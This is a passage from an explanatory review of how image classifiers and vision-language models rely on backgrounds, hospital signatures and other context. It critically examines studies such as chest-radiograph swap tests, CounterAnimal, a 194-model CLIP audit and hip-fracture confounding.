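| RAD-DINO classifier | Image only | 72.2 (findings only) | 17.7 | 59.5 | 41.8 |

(The score for Gemma differs slightly from the difference between its columns because it uses only questions that the model answered under both swaps.)

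Every answer from LLaVA-Med-7B, a medical vision-language model, was yes, regardless of what the radiograph showed. Mistral-Small-4-119B changed some answers when the radiograph was swapped, but almost as often when the new one had the same label as when it had the opposite label. The opposite-label swap alone would have suggested that this model was using the findings to some extent, but the same-label swap shows that it was reacting to a different picture.

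The other four systems use the image, but they changed only about half of their correct answers when the label reversed. This is partly because they are inaccurate, and comparing the two swaps helps separate inaccuracy from a default answer. A system that is 70% accurate on both positive and negative cases would be right on 70% of the replacement radiographs after either swap. These four were right on 74% to 82% after a same-label swap and on 48% to 60% after an opposite-label swap, so they tended to stick to their original answer. This tendency varied greatly between findings. When the label reversed, they changed 67% to 92% of their correct answers on pneumonia and consolidation (lung tissue filled with fluid or other material), but three of the four changed fewer than 6% on atelectasis (a partial collapse of the lung).

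The image classifier has a similar gap, although it never receives a question. It has a separate predictor for each finding, and each predictor probably learned how common its finding was in the training data. An image model can therefore give a default answer, just as a language model can.

A score of 100 is unrealistic because software extracted most of the labels from radiologists' reports. Two radiologists who read 200 of the cases, half of them positive, agreed with the labels 86% and 82% of the time, equivalent to 72 and 64 on the swap score's scale. The eight systems agreed with the labels on 50% to 73% of the same cases, equivalent to 0 to 46.

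Swapping radiographs can change the context as well as the finding. Radiographs of patients with and without pneumonia may also differ in whether they show a breathing tube or were taken with a portable scanner, so a model whose answers match the labels may be relying on those differences. Lotfinia and colleagues repeated the analysis on 680 questions where all three radiographs had the same view (the direction in which the X-rays pass through the chest). The four systems scored 16.1 to 33.5 on these questions, compared with 22.7 to 41.8 on all the questions. The view may account for some of the difference, but the subset also contains different cases. A cleaner test would edit a radiograph so that only the finding changed.

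The researchers blacked out the box that a radiologist had drawn around the finding. This changed between 6.3% and 33.5% of correct answers, depending on which of the four systems was tested. Blacking out a rectangle of the same size elsewhere, usually at the mirrored position on the other side of the chest, changed 2.8% to 15.3%. Covering the finding had the larger effect on every system, so at least some of their answers depend on the marked region.

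The unchanged answers may have come from evidence still visible outside the boxes rather than from context. When the two radiologists read the blacked-out images, they changed only 38.4% and 13.3% of their own correct answers. They had been told to use the rest of the image when a rectangle covered what they needed, and many findings extend beyond one box. Two radiologists also checked a sample of 120 boxes. One judged that only 58 covered the main location of the finding, and the other judged that only 47 did.

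A model's confidence cannot replace these tests. Qwen3-VL-32B gave an average probability of 82.3% to the correct answers that changed when the box was blacked out, and 93.5% to those that did not. The other systems that use the image showed the same pattern. The swaps require only a model's answers, so anyone who can query a model can run them. When Lotfinia and colleagues repeated them on 1,380 questions from a second hospital, every system fell into the same category. Their audit included no closed commercial models, and it covered yes-or-no questions, whereas clinicians mainly use these systems to write reports.

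### Probes and internal interventions

Researchers with access to a model's internals often start with a probe, a small classifier that learns to predict a property, such as the hospital, from the network's activations (the numbers its layers compute for an input). If the probe predicts the hospital correctly, the activations contain information about the hospital, but the network may not use it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of methods for studying networks internally, gives the example of information left over from earlier processing that later layers ignore.

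Another review, *Probing Classifiers* (2021), explains that many researchers prefer linear probes because a complex probe may learn to compute the property from details that the network doesn't use. But even a linear probe measures only what can be read from the activations.

A stronger test changes the activations and checks whether the answer changes. *Amnesic Probing* (2020) removes a property from a language model's activations and measures the effect on the model's main task. For a pneumonia detector, the equivalent would be to erase the information about the hospital and see whether the diagnoses change. A related method, activation patching, replaces activations with those from a different input.

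Unlike image swaps, these interventions test the model's own computation, but it is hard to remove only the information under study. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) used a similar method on the language model GPT-2, removing 96 of its 144 attention heads, the components that pass information between words. It warns that the resulting errors may not be due to losing the property under study, because other information may have been removed too. The problem is likely to be worse for context that correlates with the disease. If most pneumonia patients come from one hospital, the activations that indicate the hospital may overlap with those that indicate pneumonia, and erasing one could damage the other.

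### Varying how strongly a model encodes an attribute

In *Detecting Shortcut Learning for Fair Medical AI using Shortcut Testing*, Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2022) train many versions of a model that encode an attribute more or less strongly, rather than erasing anything from a finished model. They then check whether the pattern of errors changes with the strength of the encoding.

The main example is a network that detects pleural effusion, fluid around the lungs, in radiographs from the NIH. A linear probe on the network's features predicted patients' ages with an average error of 11.9 years. Always guessing the average age gave an error of 13.6 years, and a network trained to predict age had an error of 6.4 years. The effusion network therefore encoded some information about age, although nobody had trained it to do so. Its error rates also varied with age, but this could have happened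 for other reasons.

To find out whether the two facts were connected, the researchers added a second output that predicted age from the same features. During training, they multiplied the updates from this output by a chosen number. A positive number made the features encode more about age, and a negative one made them encode less. They trained 125 networks, with five random starts for each of 25 settings. For each network, they measured how well a probe could predict age and how steeply the rates of correct and false alarms changed with the patient's age. If the network uses age as a shortcut, these rates should change more steeply with age in the versions that encode age more strongly.

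In the original data, patients with effusion were only about three years older on average than those without it. The correlation between encoding age and unequal errors was weak but statistically significant, at 0.22, where 1 is a perfect correlation. Brown and colleagues then dropped some patients to widen the age gap to 11.2 years, and the correlation rose to 0.67. When they balanced the ages instead, they found no significant correlation.

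The same experiment shows that a probe alone can't establish how much a model uses the information it encodes. Brown and colleagues compared networks trained on balanced data with networks trained on data with a widened age gap, using networks that encoded age about equally well (probe errors of 8.5 to 9.5 years). Error rates differed by an average of 1.6% per decade of age in the networks trained on balanced data, compared with 47% in those trained on the data with the widened gap.

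The method also flagged a network that detects an enlarged heart, because its errors became more unequal between Black and White patients as it encoded race more strongly (a correlation of 0.47). A network that detects acne encoded age strongly and missed acne more often in older patients. Patients with acne were 18.6 years younger on average than patients with other skin conditions. But the corresponding correlation was 0.18 and not statistically significant, so Brown and colleagues concluded that a shortcut was probably not the main cause. They suggest that acne may look different in older patients, or that its labels may be less reliable.

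That conclusion is less secure than it sounds, because the 0.18 for acne is close to the 0.22 that counted as evidence of a shortcut for effusion, though the two results fall on opposite sides of the usual significance threshold (p = 0.07 and p = 0.02). Brown and colleagues state that their test detects whether a training set-up has a shortcut but does not measure how large its effect is. The test also needs a record of the attribute for each patient, and it requires retraining the model many times, which a hospital that buys a finished product cannot do.

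Brown and colleagues use "shortcut" in a narrower sense than Geirhos and colleagues. They say an attribute acts as a shortcut if using it makes errors more unequal without considerably improving accuracy. This definition allows for age being a legitimate clue to disease, but someone has to decide how much improvement in accuracy is enough.

### Saliency maps

A saliency map highlights the pixels in the input to which the model's output responds most. It can show where the model responds without showing why. In Zech and colleagues' radiographs, for example, haze from infection and the grey scale of a scanner can occupy the same pixels of the lung, so a map that highlights the lung could mean that the model is responding to either one.

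In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested saliency maps on models whose flaws they had planted. They trained networks to estimate bone age from hand radiographs, to assess knee radiographs and to name dog breeds. In some training sets, one class always carried an extra signal: a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background. To confirm that a network relied on the signal, they added it to new images and checked that more than 85% of the network's answers switched to that class. They needed this swap test to know what the maps should show before they could judge them.

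When the inspector knew about the tag and looked at images that contained it, the maps worked fairly well. On the hand radiographs, their similarity to an ideal map that highlights only the tag was 0.65 to 0.81, where 1 means identical. But maps from networks that did not rely on the tag still scored 0.46 to 0.61, so an inspector could easily reject a sound model. None of the methods reliably showed when a network relied on the blurred background.

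If nobody suspects a tag, an inspector may look only at images without one. Adebayo and colleagues compared the maps that flawed and sound networks produced for such images and considered them too similar to raise concern. Their results only partly support this, since three of the four methods gave similarities between 0.35 and 0.39 on the hand radiographs, which the researchers' own scale classes as weak. Still, an inspector normally has no sound copy of the model for comparison.

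Their study with 200 participants, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model before, is more convincing. Participants rated how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). For flawed classifiers, the median rating was 4 without any explanation. It was 3 with an explanation but no warning about possible signals, so the explanations made people more cautious but did not lead them to reject the model. The median fell to 2 only among participants who knew about the possible signals and used TCAV, a method that measures how strongly the output responds to a concept that the user names. Among those who had the same warning and a saliency map, it was still 3.

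Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, asked whether saliency maps lack the necessary information or people fail to see it. They trained 100 flawed and 100 sound networks on images of simple shapes, then trained a classifier to use the networks' explanations to tell the two kinds apart. On networks it had not seen before, the classifier was right 72% to 83% of the time with saliency maps, compared with 50% by chance, and 80% to 89% of the time when the explanation was a list of the most influential training images. The explanations often contain the information, but in a form that people can't see. This doesn't yet give inspectors a usable tool, because the classifier learned from dozens of networks already known to share the same flaw.

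### Searching for context that nobody thought to test

Swaps and probes both require someone to choose what to swap or which property to predict. *SPELUNKA* (Parent, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for finding candidates without that choice. It applies to models that score how well an image fits a text query, as in image search.

The method first has another model write a caption for every image in a collection. A language model extracts the objects and descriptions from the captions, and a clustering step merges words with the same meaning, such as "TV" and "television". The model under examination then ranks the images for a query. For each extracted item e, SPELUNKA calculates

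Δ(e) = share of the top-ranked images with e − share of all images with e

and reports the items for which this difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

A model called AIMV2 ranked a collection of face photographs by how well they matched the query "person". Captions mentioned an Asian woman 18.7 percentage points more often among the top-ranked images than in the whole collection, and an Asian man 16.9 points more often. Smiling was 12.3 points more common. Every image shows a person, so none of these features should make an image a better match. Parent and colleagues repeated the search on a second collection of faces, and 14 of 15 associations across several models had the same direction. This suggests that the associations come from the models rather than from one set of photographs.

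Parent and colleagues show that any biases in the captioning model need not reverse the result. Suppose the captions mention a feature in a share α of the images that contain it and in a share β of those that don't. The measured difference is (α − β) times the true one. If captions mention 70% of real smiles and wrongly report a smile in 10% of other images, a true difference of 20 points appears as 12. The sign is correct whenever α is larger than β. However, the proof assumes that both rates are the same for the top-ranked images as for the rest. A captioning model trained on similar web data could share the examined model's associations and make more mistakes on the images that rank highest.

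To check how much the associations explain, Parent and colleagues used them to predict which images would rank in the top 5% for a query. With 16 items per query, the predictions had an average AUC of 0.93. The items are therefore closely related to the ranking, but they are not necessarily context. For example, a flat screen may predict a high rank for "TV" because it is part of the television. The researchers acknowledge that their method finds associations by frequency and does not judge whether they are relevant or harmful.

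An item on SPELUNKA's list is therefore a candidate for a swap test, such as editing a smile onto the same face and checking whether its rank changes. The list can include only what a caption would mention, so compression settings and differences between scanners are unlikely to appear on it.

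## How much do image classifiers depend on background and surrounding objects?

### Animals in front of unfamiliar cameras

Wildlife cameras come close to a natural swap test because each fixed camera records a nearly constant background, and the same species walk past many cameras. In *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, Beery, van Horn and Perona (2018) used 57,868 images from 20 cameras in the American Southwest. They fine-tuned a convolutional network pretrained on ImageNet to classify 15 classes of animal at ten of the locations. They then tested it on images taken on other days at those ten locations and at nine locations not used in training.

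The network misclassified 19.1% of the images from familiar locations and 41.0% of those from new ones. Beery and colleagues then cropped each image to a box around the animal, to remove most of the background, and trained the network again. The error rate fell to 8.1% at familiar locations and 19.6% at new ones. Cropping roughly halved the gap, from 21.9 percentage points to 11.5, but the error rate was still more than twice as high at new locations.

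Cropping also makes a distant animal fill the frame, so removing the background may not account for all of the improvement. The remaining gap must come mostly from something other than distant scenery. Some cameras used infrared light and others a white flash, and animals passed at different angles and distances. In one cropped image from a new location, the classifier labeled a bobcat in an unfamiliar pose as a raccoon with 84% confidence.

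The network may also have used the location as a prior. Each camera recorded its own mix of species, so recognising the place would help a network predict which animal was in the image, much as recognising the hospital can help it predict pneumonia. Beery and colleagues thought differences in species frequency probably did not explain the gap, because the overall mix was similar at familiar and new locations. But that comparison pools all the cameras in each set, so it can't rule out that the network had learned which animals visit each camera.

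The ability to detect animals transferred to new locations better than the ability to identify them. On single images, a detector's mean average precision was about 77% at familiar locations and 71% at new ones. This score is higher when a detector finds more animals with fewer false alarms. Using the most confident detection from a short burst of images raised the score to about 85% at both.

More training images also helped the classifier, but slowly. Beery and colleagues estimated that it needed about 10,000 training examples of a class to have the same error rate at new locations as it had at familiar ones with 500. They based this on lines that fit the data loosely, so the factor of 20 is only a rough guide.

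Two other early test sets use everyday objects. ObjectNet (2019) shows objects in unusual positions and rooms, which changes the view of the object as well as its surroundings. ImageNet-9 (2020) recombines the foregrounds and backgrounds of ImageNet photographs. The object stays the same, but the editing may make it harder to recognise.

### People and networks in the wrong surroundings

An experiment with people shows how much the editing can matter. *When Pigs Fly* (Bomatter, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) compares several networks with human results from earlier work by Zhang, Tseng and Kreiman. People saw an image for a fifth of a second and typed a word for the object at a marked position. The objects came in four sizes, from less than 1 degree of the visual field to between 7 and 9 degrees. Each appeared in its original photograph, pasted onto another background that suited it, pasted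 onto one that did not, or with almost nothing around it.

Context helped people most when the object was small. They named 56.0% of the smallest objects in the original photographs but only 10.1% when almost nothing surrounded the objects. For the largest objects, the figures were 88.7% and 77.4%. We would expect this from Bayes' rule, since a prior influences the answer more when the evidence from the object itself is weak.

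| Accuracy (%) | Smallest, original scene | Smallest, pasted on suitable background | Smallest, pasted on wrong background | Largest, original scene | Largest, pasted on suitable background | Largest, pasted on wrong background |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 56.0 | 18.8 | 5.9 | 88.7 | 70.7 | 59.0 |
| CRTNet | 50.2 | 43.9 | 10.6 | 92.9 | 87.7 | 66.4 |
| CATNet | 37.5 | 29.2 | 3.6 | 81.8 | 78.9 | 47.6 |
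| Faster R-CNN | 24.9 | 10.9 | 5.9 | 71.5 | 64.3 | 55.0 |
| DenseNet | 13.1 | 10.0 | 11.2 | 74.9 | 67.2 | 63.5 |

CRTNet and CATNet process the object and its surroundings separately and then combine them. Faster R-CNN is a widely used object detector. DenseNet receives only the object and a few pixels around it.

People's accuracy on the smallest objects was 37 percentage points lower when the objects were pasted onto suitable backgrounds than in the original scenes, and 50 points lower when the backgrounds were wrong. Most of the 50-point drop therefore occurs even without a wrong background. Bomatter and colleagues suggest that the pasted objects may have unnatural edges or be the wrong size for the scene, or that the original photograph contained clues specific to it. Only the loss of those clues, and perhaps the wrong size, is a loss of context. DenseNet also lost 8 points on the largest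 objects when they were pasted onto suitable backgrounds, even though it had almost no background to use.

A fairer measure is the difference in accuracy between the two pasted versions. The wrong background lowers people's accuracy by 13 points on the smallest objects, 26 and 27 on the two middle sizes, and 12 on the largest. People recognised so few of the smallest objects that their accuracy had little room to fall. Depending on object size, accuracy falls by 21 to 40 points for CRTNet and 26 to 47 for CATNet. These two networks were designed to use context, and they depend on it more than people do at every size. DenseNet's accuracy never falls by more than 7 points. Comparing overall accuracy is less informative, because people could type any word whereas the networks had learned a fixed list of 55 classes.

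Bomatter and colleagues then avoided pasting by rendering objects in a virtual home, which let them break one expectation at a time. They lifted objects 25 centimetres into the air without support, put them in unlikely places, such as a microwave in a bathroom, or made them two to four times as large as normal. In some images they combined lifting with an unlikely place, and in others they replaced the surroundings with plain grey or random noise.

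Each change made people less accurate. The effect of size is the most surprising, because larger objects are normally easier to recognise. Misleading context can be worse for people than no context. They did slightly worse when a small object floated in the air than when it had no surroundings, and much worse when it was also in an unlikely place.

CRTNet showed a similar pattern. It makes one prediction from the object alone and another from the object and its surroundings, then combines them:

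final prediction = p × prediction from object + (1 − p) × prediction from object and context

Here p is the network's estimate of how reliable its object-only prediction is. Normal context raised CRTNet's accuracy by about 4% for both small and large objects. Across 12 conditions (six kinds of scene and two object sizes), CRTNet's accuracies correlated with people's at 0.89, compared with 0.73 for Faster R-CNN and 0.66 for DenseNet.

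However, a version of CRTNet that used only the object prediction also reached 0.89. Matching people's average accuracy in 12 conditions is therefore weak evidence that a network uses context the way people do.

*The Impact of Scene Context on Visual Object Recognition* (Zafer, 2024) covers the part on people and monkeys from a comparison that also included neural networks. The study used ten versions of each of 60 photographs, including versions with the surroundings blurred, removed or replaced. People and two trained monkeys saw each image for a tenth of a second, then chose between two objects. Wrong surroundings lowered accuracy by up to 13% in people and 10.4% in monkeys.

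The researchers then measured how well each of 18 networks explained the pattern shared by people and monkeys. When they averaged the results within each of the ten kinds of context, most networks explained all of it, but so did a simple classifier that used raw pixels. On individual images, no network explained more than about 70% of it. The same kinds of context are therefore difficult for networks and primates, but the particular images that are difficult often differ.

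### CLIP models and CounterAnimal

Most of these networks learned from images labeled from a fixed list. CLIP models learn from images and captions from the web, and they score how well an image fits a text. To classify a photograph, the user writes a sentence for each possible answer, such as "A photo of a flamingo", and the model's answer is the sentence with the highest score. This is called zero-shot classification because the model needs no further training for the task.

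CLIP models did well on test sets that had been difficult for ImageNet networks, which suggested that CLIP might depend less on context. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features*, argue that those test sets reflected the weaknesses of ImageNet networks and not those of CLIP. They built a new test set, CounterAnimal, from photographs on the nature website iNaturalist. They labelled each photograph's background by hand, discarded pictures where the animal was hard to see, and ran one CLIP model on the rest. For each animal, photographs with the background on which the model did best formed the "easy" group, and those with the background on which it did worst formed the "hard" group. They kept the 45 animals for which the model's accuracy differed by more than 5 percentage points between the two groups, a total of 13,100 photographs.

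The CLIP model used to select the photographs recognised 97.6% of polar bears on snow and 70.9% on grass. For vultures, its accuracy was 87.8% against the sky and 41.8% in trees. Over the whole set, its accuracy fell from 67.1% on the easy photographs to 37.0% on the hard ones. Accuracy fell by 9 to 24 percentage points for the other CLIP models and by 8 to 20 for networks trained only on ImageNet.

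The model used to sort the backgrounds lost 30 points partly because the groups were based on its own accuracy. Sorting this way picks out that model's particular weaknesses, whatever their cause, along with some chance errors. With about 150 photographs per animal in each group, a 5-point difference can easily arise by chance. Three models with the same architecture but different training data lost 22 to 24 points, which suggests that the selection inflated the original drop by roughly 6 to 8 points.

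Wang and colleagues deliberately chose photographs that were difficult for a CLIP model, which also makes it hard to compare CLIP models with ImageNet networks. One CLIP model and one ImageNet network had about the same accuracy on the easy photographs (85%), but on the hard ones the CLIP model lost 15.1 points and the ImageNet network lost 10.0. Wang and colleagues conclude that ImageNet networks are more robust to the correlations in CounterAnimal. *From What to How* (2025) reports that CLIP is more robust to spurious correlations than linear classifiers, using test images that included 50 artefacts already known from earlier research. The ranking seems to depend on which models' mistakes researchers used to build the test.

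Another objection is that the easy and hard photographs differ in more than their backgrounds. A vulture in the sky is usually flying, while one in a tree has its wings folded. *Concept Regions Matter* (2025) attributes CounterAnimal errors more to changes in viewpoint and scale and confusion between similar species than to the background. *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (2025) tested this with OCCAM, a method that separates the object from its background before classifying it. For some CLIP models, the accuracy gap between easy and hard photographs hardly changed, at about 10% for one model and 6% for another. Those gaps can't be due to the background alone. They are also close to the smallest gaps in CounterAnimal, so the background may contribute little to the best models' errors on these photographs.

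*Concept Regions Matter* introduces a replacement, COVAR, which edits images to vary the background, viewpoint and scale for each kind of object. For the 2026 conference version, people rated how well the edits preserved the main object, giving an average of 4.86 out of 5. The ratings suggest that the object was well preserved, but people could not have judged whether the edits left traces that only a network would detect, like those cameras leave.

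### Depth, size and training data

Among ImageNet networks, deeper ones seem better at ignoring the background. In *Depth in convolutional neural networks solves scene segmentation*, Seijdel, Tsakmakidis and colleagues (2020) compared networks of increasing depth and concluded that depth is enough to separate an object from its background. The CounterAnimal results agree with this. In one family of convolutional networks, the drop in accuracy from easy to hard photographs shrinks from 18.3 points with 18 layers to 13.6 with 101.

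The deeper networks also recognise more animals on the easy backgrounds, so part of their smaller drop may reflect better recognition in general. But Hermann and colleagues found that deeper networks relied more on the easier-to-extract feature in their artificial data. Extra layers can help a network isolate the object or exploit the background, depending on the data.

Wang and colleagues examined how model size and training data affect the drop in CLIP models, leaving out the selecting model's architecture and training set. Among models trained on LAION-2B, a set of about two billion captioned web images, the drop was 20.0 points for a small model and 10.6 for the largest. More data alone made little difference. Going from 400 million to two billion LAION images reduced the drop from 20.9 to 20.0 points in one architecture and from 17.6 to 16.0 in another.

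Filtering the data had a larger effect. In the same two architectures, models trained on the carefully filtered DataComp and DFN collections had drops 4 to 7 points smaller than models trained on LAION-2B. Architecture does not explain this difference, and neither does image editing, since both groups of photographs are unedited. The comparison cannot show how much of the improvement comes from ignoring backgrounds and how much from recognising animals better in unusual poses.

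CLIP's training method doesn't seem to prevent reliance on backgrounds by itself. Wang and colleagues trained CLIP models further on pictures in which each class of object appeared against its own background colour 80% of the time. When the colours changed, these models did no better than models trained on labels in the ordinary way. Naming the colour as well as the object in the captions didn't help, although it should have let the models learn that the two are separate.

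Two early chat models built on CLIP-type image encoders also did worse on the hard photographs. When choosing among 20 names, MiniGPT4's accuracy fell from 48.0% to 39.7%, a loss of about a sixth of its correct answers, and LLaVA-1.5's fell from 40.1% to 30.1%, a loss of about a quarter. These drops are smaller in percentage points than those of most CLIP models, but the chat models started from much lower accuracy.

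### The audit of 194 models

In *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias*, Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos (2026) tested how widely these findings hold by auditing 194 openly available CLIP-type models. The models have 63 million to 3.6 billion weights and were trained on datasets of 13 million to 12.8 billion examples.

The main measure is worst-group accuracy. The researchers divide the test images into groups, one for each combination of label and context, and calculate the accuracy in each. Then:

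worst-group accuracy = the lowest accuracy in any group

Accuracy on the worst group shows when a model fails completely on a rare group, which an average can hide. The two tests were hair colour in CelebA, where the worst group is usually blond men, and UrbanCars, where the model must tell city cars from country cars. Each UrbanCars image combines a car with a city or country background and a second object, such as a traffic light or a cow, which gives eight groups. In the hardest groups, both the background and the second object point to the wrong answer. Every UrbanCars image is a composite, so pasting makes all the groups harder to classify. Pasting is therefore less likely to explain differences between these groups than differences between pasted images and originals.

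| Measure | Correlation with model size | Correlation with amount of training data | Average change when only model size increases (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet accuracy | 0.68 | 0.59 | +2.6 |
| CelebA worst-group accuracy | 0.48 | 0.57 | −0.6 |
| UrbanCars worst-group accuracy | 0.05 | 0.41 | −4.2 |

The last column compares models of different sizes within the same family, with the same training data and image settings. The larger model did better on ImageNet in 25 of 26 comparisons. On UrbanCars, the larger model did better in 12 and the smaller in 13. The average fall of 4.2 points comes entirely from the SigLIP and SigLIP2 families, and the other 17 comparisons average a gain of about 1.5 points. In SigLIP2, for example, worst-group accuracy fell from 82.4% in the smallest model to 34.4% in the next size up. The audit is therefore better evidence that size has an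 unpredictable effect than that it has a harmful one.

On CounterAnimal, by contrast, larger models did steadily better. The two tests differ even for models of the same sizes trained on the same data. Among models trained on LAION-2B, the H model had a smaller CounterAnimal drop than the smaller L model (12.6 points, down from 16.0) but a lower UrbanCars worst-group accuracy (48.8%, down from 72.8%). The even larger bigG model did best of the three on both tests. *From What to How* also found that larger CLIP models were consistently more robust.

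The second object in UrbanCars may explain part of the disagreement, since CounterAnimal varies mainly the background. Sarridis and colleagues found that the correlation between model size and accuracy was 0.49 on UrbanCars images where only the background was misleading, 0.25 where only the second object was, and 0.16 where both were. They suggest that larger models are better at using context, which helps when the context is right. But all three correlations are positive, so larger models did not tend to do worse even when both cues were misleading.

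Another possible cause is the wording used to describe the two types of car. UrbanCars has only two possible answers, and the wording can make a model lean towards one of them, such as "city", for every car. That model will have a low worst-group accuracy even if it ignores the background. When the researchers used 80 sentence templates instead of one, the correlation with model size rose from 0.05 to 0.19. It was still much weaker than on ImageNet, so wording explains only part of the result.

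Sarridis and colleagues consider the amount of training data a more reliable predictor than model size, but much of the range in accuracy comes from very small training sets. Models trained on 13 million unfiltered examples averaged 21.2% on the worst UrbanCars group, but only 3.8% on ImageNet, so they could hardly recognise anything. Among large collections, more data seems to make little difference. Models trained on LAION averaged 60.3% with 400 million examples and 62.2% with two billion. Models trained on CommonPool, an unfiltered web collection, averaged 62.0% with one billion and 60.8% with 12.8 billion. These averages mix different architectures, but they fit Wang and colleagues' finding that data quantity alone has little effect.

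Models trained on the filtered DFNDR-2B collection averaged 78.7% on UrbanCars, compared with 54.1% for models trained on the unfiltered CommonCrawl-2.5B. Sarridis and colleagues attribute this gap of about 25 points to filtering alone, but the two averages come from different sets of models, so the gap is weaker evidence for the effect of data quality than it appears. CommonPool-1B and its filtered counterpart, DataComp-1B, both averaged 62.0% on UrbanCars, although the filtered data gave much better results on ImageNet and CelebA. In comparisons that changed only the training data, filtered and larger collections still tended to do better, which agrees with the CounterAnimal results. The size of the benefit varies too much between tests to give a single figure.

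Finer image detail also helped on UrbanCars. Many of these models divide an image into square patches before processing it. Increasing the patch width from 16 to 32 pixels lowered worst-group accuracy by an average of 6.8 points in seven matched comparisons, but made little difference on CelebA. A small car may be harder to recognise in large patches, which would make the model depend more on the car's surroundings.

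The best models resist both kinds of misleading context fairly well. A SigLIP model scored 89.2% on the worst CelebA group and 86.4% on the worst UrbanCars group. ImageNet accuracy does not show which models are more resistant. The SigLIP model scored 83.1% on ImageNet, and another model with 83.0% scored only 31.2% on the worst UrbanCars group.

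## What do medical-image models read besides the disease?

Few people could tell from a chest radiograph which hospital took it, but neural networks can do so easily. One that Zech and colleagues trained correctly identified the hospital system for over 99.9% of test images from Mount Sinai and the NIH and for 95.6% of those from Indiana. One strong clue was the metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image to mark left or right, because it often differed between hospitals. Removing the token would not have hidden the hospital. When the researchers divided each of 100 NIH images into 49 regions, the network assigned an average of about 36 regions per image to the NIH with at least 95% certainty. This count may overstate how much of the image identifies the hospital, because the network's score for each region also depends on the surrounding pixels.

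### Training on one hospital system or two

A pneumonia model does not necessarily use this signature. Zech and colleagues trained one pneumonia model on images from both Mount Sinai and NIH, and others on images from one system alone. The jointly trained model is easier to understand when compared with the others.

| Training images | AUC at Mount Sinai | AUC at NIH | AUC on both mixed together | AUC in Indiana |
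|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.695 | 0.750 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.802 | 0.717 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.805 | 0.733 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

Training on both hospital systems hardly changed how well a model ranked the images within either one. The large gain appeared only when the researchers combined the two test sets, and ranking those combined images by hospital alone gives an AUC of 0.861.

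The jointly trained model still did better in Indiana than the other two, although Indiana had so few pneumonia cases that the difference could be chance. So there is no sign that learning about the hospitals made it worse at detecting pneumonia there. But its internal score overstated how well it would do elsewhere. With the alarm threshold set low enough to catch at least 95% of pneumonia cases, the model would wrongly flag 29% of the images without pneumonia in the mixed test set and 77% in Indiana, where it would raise about 2,900 false alarms to find 38 cases.

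### Changing only the prevalence

These hospital systems differ in more than prevalence, the share of cases with the condition. Most of the Mount Sinai images came from portable machines on inpatient wards, while all the Indiana images came from outpatients. Any of these differences could make a model do worse in Indiana.

To isolate the effect of prevalence, Zech and colleagues built five datasets, each with 10,000 patients from Mount Sinai and 10,000 from the NIH. In every dataset, 5% of the patients had pneumonia, and it was equally common in men and women. The datasets differed only in how the pneumonia cases were split between the two hospital systems. The third column of the table shows the AUC from ranking patients by hospital system alone, calculated from the prevalence of pneumonia in each system.

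| Prevalence at Mount Sinai | Prevalence at NIH | AUC from hospital alone | Model's internal AUC | Model's AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.76 | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.71 | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.50 | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.71 | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.76 | 0.849 | 0.683 |

When pneumonia was equally common at the NIH and Mount Sinai, the model did about as well in Indiana as on its internal test. As the prevalences moved apart, the internal AUC rose and the Indiana AUC fell. This happened even when the NIH had more pneumonia, the reverse of the real data, so the effect doesn't depend on something peculiar to Mount Sinai. The training sets were the same size and had the same number of pneumonia cases, so the hospital signature is the obvious explanation for the higher internal scores.

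The lower scores in Indiana are harder to explain. All the Indiana images come from one system, so knowing the hospital should not affect how well a model ranks them. A model trained on skewed data may have learned less about lungs because the hospital already accounted for most of the labels, as the theory of gradient starvation predicts. It may also have ranked some Indiana images higher because they looked more like Mount Sinai's. Or its training data may have had too little variety, since 99% of the pneumonia cases in the most skewed datasets came from a single system. With 39 positive cases, the decline itself is uncertain. The 95% confidence interval is 0.645 to 0.819 for the balanced model and 0.552 to 0.730 for the lowest-scoring one. The gap between internal and external scores is much better established than the decline in Indiana.

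### Matching hip-fracture patients

A model can also learn to use context within one health system. Badgeley and colleagues used 23,557 hip radiographs from Mount Sinai, about 3% of which showed a fracture. A model given only care-process variables, such as the scanner, had an AUC of 0.89, compared with 0.78 for their image model. Adding the image to these variables did not improve performance.

A model can predict a broken bone from which scanner was used, because hospitals send patients along different routes depending on how ill they look, and each route has its own machines and waiting times. These care-process variables therefore reflect what staff suspected before anyone took the image.

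The researchers then tested the image model on matched sets. For each set, they paired all 207 test images that showed a fracture with the most similar images that did not, using more variables to judge similarity in each successive set.

| Variables matched | AUC of the image model |
|---|---|
| None, full test set | 0.78 |
| None, random images without fracture | 0.77 |
| Age and sex | 0.76 |
| Age, sex, body mass index, pain and recent fall | 0.67 |
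| All of these and care-process variables | 0.52 |

The last figure has a 95% confidence interval of 0.46 to 0.58, so the model was no better than chance. Matching by age and sex alone, which a careful auditor might try first, would have revealed almost none of the problem. The drop to 0.67 is only partly due to the patients' traits, because matching on their symptoms also happened to even out the fracture rates on the two most-used scanners.

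Badgeley and colleagues conclude that the model predicted fractures indirectly through these variables, not from the fracture itself. This is convincing for their model, but that model had little chance of detecting fractures directly. They shrank each radiograph to 299 by 299 pixels and passed it through a network trained on everyday photographs, whose weights they did not change. They then reduced the network's output to the ten numbers that captured the most variation between images, and fitted a simple classifier to those. Of all the recorded variables, the scanner model was the best predictor of eight of the ten numbers. This compression probably erased fine fracture lines, and only 572 training images had a fracture. The experiment shows that a model that can hardly detect fractures may still reach a respectable AUC of 0.78.

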